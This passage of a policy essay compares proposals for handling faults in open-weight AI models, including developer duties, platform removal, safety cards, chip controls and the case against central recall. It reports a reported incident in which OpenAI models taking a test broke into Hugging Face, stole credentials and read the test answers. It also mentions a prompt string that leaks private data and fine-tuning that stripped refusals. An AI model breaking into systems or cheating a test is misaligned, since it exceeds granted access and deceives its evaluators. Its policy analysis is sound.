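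China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards, gives a shorter list of duties in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues, who cite that version but call it 2.0 in their text, report that it asks model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify which uses they prohibit. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noted growing Chinese concern about the abuse of open-source models.

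A duty to inform users would help the software firm if it covered faults that emerge after release as well as those already known. The proposal also makes downloaders responsible for what they do with the model. That may work for a furniture retailer that wants to behave well, but a fraudster will ignore it.

### Responsibility that follows control

Long lists can make it hard to tell which party failed. In his dri.es essay, Drupal founder Dries Buytaert proposes instead that responsibility fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Model creators would answer for testing and release, and distributors for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact. Product builders would answer for what their product can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. Several parties could be responsible for the same incident because each had a different chance to prevent it.

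Buytaert once wanted a regulator for software modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. But the agency approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Buytaert now prefers a comparison with driving, where manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards and drivers have to pass a test. In many US states, a bar can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

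The principle suggests that the retailer could deal with the odd string by limiting the private material it gives Alder, a remedy easily left out of lists of duties. The string makes Alder reveal private material it has been given, so if the chat window could look up only the logged-in customer's orders, a stranger who pasted in the string would learn nothing about anyone else. The retailer can make this change without a new version of Alder, and it would also protect customers against similar strings that nobody has found yet. Limiting access would not fix the cleaning advice, because there the answer itself is dangerous.

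Buytaert's final list of duties omits modifiers, although the essay mentions fine-tuning as a separate step. By the same principle, the software firm should answer for the training that weakened Alder-Support's refusals. But Alder's developer had chosen how thoroughly to train those refusals, and the principle doesn't settle how to divide the blame between them. Control can also be mostly nominal. The retailer, for example, controls its chat window's settings but may not employ anybody who understands them.

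### Accountability before release

Only the developer can decide whether to publish the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, therefore call open-weight developers the "first line of defence". They argue that a developer should assess a model against the best available standards before release, and should withhold it if it can't be released safely. They don't want to rely on licences, which they consider hard to enforce.

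One proposal sets out several levels of openness. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting its weights. Government AI safety institutes would work out the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Security agencies would set up teams to respond to incidents, and developers would have to invest in the restricted-access schemes.

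Restricted access would make later repairs easier, because the developer would know who held the weights and could warn them all. For a fully open model, the scheme offers little help with flaws that the tests miss. Alder's developer could meet every standard, fail to find the odd string, and have no clear duty to fix the problem a year later.

The scheme also depends on developers using similar thresholds. When the report came out in July 2025, Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure that danger. Still, one developer's caution achieves less if another publishes a model with similar abilities. Özcan and colleagues also describe TAR, the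 tamper-resistant training method, as promising, although Qi, Wei and colleagues had already broken it in 2024.

### Platforms, distributors and chips

After a model's release, those who distribute copies can do more than the developer alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, recommends withdrawing a harmful model and replacing it with a safer one. Stopping downloads slows the model's spread, and a good replacement gives people a reason to stop using the old one.

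Tse and colleagues cite this UK AI Security Institute document when they describe platforms and deployers as the main points of control left after release. But the Institute counts filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model among the most important measures, and both depend mainly on the developer. The document mentions distribution platforms only in connection with tools for tracing models, which the Institute expects to spread slowly unless platforms build them in.

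The practical case for giving platforms more duties is still good, since they are few, easy to find and able to act on thousands of models at once. They have removed malware within days but have been much less consistent with models whose makers stripped the safeguards. Partnership on AI considered having platforms review each model's documentation before accepting an upload. It warned that this would be difficult for developers who upload frequent revisions and might turn a neutral host into a publisher.

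As well as setting rules, Gomes would make companies that distribute open-weight models commercially bear "proportionate legal responsibility" for harm they could have foreseen. This would give cloud providers, platforms and companies that sell fine-tuning a reason to check a model's safeguards. These companies are also easier to sue than someone who modifies a model anonymously, and more likely to be able to pay. However, a large platform can't examine every model closely. If it feared being sued over any of them, it might delete every doubtful model or charge uploaders for checks that hobbyists couldn't afford.

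Gomes's other proposal is to build controls into the chips that run AI. One design, called FlexHEG, puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use it. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing anything else about it. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
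- The most powerful models would run only on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report to an authority at regular intervals, and would lose some of their capability if they failed to do so.

An international body would oversee the rules, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

Chips with updatable rules could in principle block a faulty version of a model from running, which would come closer to a true recall than anything else in these proposals. Gomes does not suggest this use, and the three rules are poorly suited to open weights. If a model could run only on registered installations, people could no longer copy and use it freely. The first rule would probably miss most cases where someone removes a model's safeguards because, as Gomes points out, this takes very little computing. The rules also wouldn't apply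 to a small model running on a laptop.

Gomes accepts that older chips would stay in use for years without such controls, and that governments could abuse the controls to watch researchers or shut out competitors. The proposed protections include requiring several parties to approve any restriction, keeping public logs and giving each rule an expiry date.

### Duties that travel with the documentation

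A modifier can act on a warning only if it knows what its model came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard form, called a safety card, for every open-weight model. It lists the models that influenced the model, the training meant to make it safe, and how it behaved when testers tried to misuse it. A model counts as an influence even if it only generated training data. The card could therefore record the kind of link in the owl experiment, which a family tree based on weights would not show.

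Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace its card. They may refer to the parent model's card but not simply copy it. They must also add their changes to the history and repeat the safety tests after a significant modification. The card has spaces for a contact address and the procedure for reporting problems.

The requirement to retest would help with introduced faults. If the software firm had asked Alder-Support the questions on the card, it would probably have noticed that the model now explained how to make poisonous gas. For the odd string, the card would work much like an AI bill of materials, by showing the retailer that warnings about Alder apply to it, but somebody would still have to send the warning and make the repair.

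Developers fill in model cards themselves and may leave out whatever makes them look bad. Chae and colleagues examined 500 popular models and found that 99.6% already had some kind of model card and 75.2% had some safety information. But they searched for keywords as broad as "environment" and "availability", so the share with useful safety information is probably lower. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords a card contained, which suggests that popularity doesn't push developers to document their models.

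Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures often fail to help ordinary consumers, but they expect modifiers to be more expert readers. That seems fair for the software firm and optimistic for the retailer. To encourage accurate model cards, they suggest outside audits, as well as badges and better visibility for well-documented models. A platform could easily check that a card names a parent model, but it would have to test the model the card describes to verify the safety results.

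### What happens to Alder under each proposal

Most proposals would make Alder's developer partly responsible for the odd string, and several would make the software firm responsible for the weakened refusals. Both can make these repairs if they have kept their training materials. The maker of the uncensored edition doesn't want to repair it, so the proposals have to rely on platforms and inference providers to stop offering it.

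Few of the proposals deal with who should pay. By default, each party pays for whatever it does. This is hardest to defend when a fault is inherited, because the software firm would have to pay to retrain Alder-Support after a mistake by Alder's developer. The developer could reply that it gave the model away and earned nothing from the firm. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to pay for the corrected version and a family patch, and for the firm to pay for testing and installing whichever it chose.

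Every scheme is weaker when the responsible party cannot be found. If the person who modified a model is anonymous, their duties have no effect unless a platform or inference provider enforces them. Checking the identity of everyone who uploads a model would help, but it would drive away researchers with good reasons to use a pseudonym.

If Alder's developer goes bankrupt, the model's training data and code may be lost, along with the best chance of a full correction. Rules could require developers to deposit these materials with a third party or pay into a repair fund, but none of the proposals includes either requirement.

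A developer in another country may still correct its model to protect its reputation. If it refuses, local authorities can more easily act against the inference providers and deployers in their own territory.

| Proposal | Inherited fault | Introduced fault | Removed safeguard | Who pays | If the responsible party is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Developer tests, monitors and may end support | Modifier and deployer add safety measures | Platform enforces its rules | Not specified | Other parties can act, but none must take over |
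| Tse and colleagues | Developer before release; wider response if the risk proves unacceptable later | Modifier, through its own procedures | Accountability left open; platforms can restrict access | Not specified | Platforms and deployers are the main parties left |
| TC260 | Developer and open-source community inform users | Downloader, once informed of its responsibilities | Developer and community specify prohibited uses | Not specified | Community can still inform users |
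| dri.es | Developer for testing; deployer for what the model can reach | Modifier, by implication | Whoever misuses the model | Not specified; by implication, whoever controlled the choice | Others answer only for their own choices |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developer, before release | Developer, through safeguards that last | Developer, by restricting dangerous weights | Developers, with help from research funders | Governments respond to the harm |
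| UK AI Security Institute | Developer pulls and replaces the model | No specific duty | Developer filters data or withholds the weights | Not specified | No specific substitute |
| Gomes | Commercial distributors, if the harm was foreseeable | Commercial distributors, including sellers of modified models | Little effect on non-commercial modifiers | Commercial distributors | Injured people may claim from a distributor that can pay |
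| Chae and colleagues | Developer discloses known problems; modifiers pass on the history | Modifier tests again and updates the card | Platform restricts repeat offenders | Not specified; testing falls to the modifier | Card goes out of date; platform can still act |

The proposals would work better together. For example, people could use safety cards to see which warnings concern them, and liability would give companies a reason to act on those warnings. But even combined, the proposals would let Alder's developer issue a warning and do nothing more, unless they also required the developer to correct serious inherited faults for as long as it reasonably could.

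### The case against a central power of recall

None of the proposals gives anyone a ready way to disable every copy of a model, and many supporters of open weights would object to one because they see it as a benefit that nobody can take the model back. A hospital that builds a service on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise its prices, go out of business or fall out with the hospital's government. The benefit is greatest in countries with few AI chips of their own. Gomes cites research that found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. A local copy of a small model gives the other countries some independence from foreign suppliers.

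Anyone with the power to recall a model could also use it by mistake. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, refers to a US government ban on Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026. Willison had the impression that officials had not understood how Fable differed from Mythos, which was less likely to refuse requests to turn security flaws into weapons. A recall system would also attract attackers, since anyone who took it over could disable thousands of products at once.

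Supporters of open weights found a practical example in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected them, and its staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

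When the safeguards on commercial models blocked that work, Hugging Face ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The company finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to anyone outside.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The models had been taking a test with questions drawn from datasets stored on Hugging Face. They broke into the live service and read the answers from its database, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*.

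GLM-5.2 had been public for only a month. CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July and found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If an authority able to recall open-weight models had responded to this assessment by disabling every copy of GLM-5.2 the next day, Hugging Face would have lost the model just before needing it. Hugging Face might have managed with an older open-weight model, but a recall could have removed that too.

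Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue, quoted by the reporters Soni and Singh, concluded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. ORF America also wants open models to be the foundation of cyber defence rather than a fallback. It points out that the systems best able to stop cyberattacks are either unreleased or available only to pre-approved organisations.

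Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack after other tools had detected it, so the episode doesn't show that open weights would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face also writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Companies with closed models could also deal with the blocked requests by approving defenders in advance. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in 2026. That would help a large company that had already applied, but not a small one that discovered an intrusion on a Sunday and had never heard of the scheme. Even an approved company would have to send its logs, including any stolen passwords, to an outside provider.

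A more serious objection is that attackers also keep their copies. OpenAI's researchers had turned off the safety guardrails for the test that led to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Anyone can do the same to an open-weight model. Experts told Axios that such models would be able to repeat the attack within months, and GLM-5.3's success in some simulated attacks that autumn suggests they were right to worry. Closed providers also have reason to be cautious, because attackers in recent breaches had disguised their requests to models as defensive work, according to Soni and Singh.

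The Hugging Face episode is a good argument against letting anyone disable copies that people already rely on, but a much weaker one against milder remedies. If Z.AI had found a serious fault in GLM-5.2 that July, it could have published a warning and a corrected version, and platforms could have stopped supplying the old one. Hugging Face could still have kept its copy and decided when to switch. But a company that had not yet downloaded the model would have had to use the corrected version, which might have refused to read the attack log.
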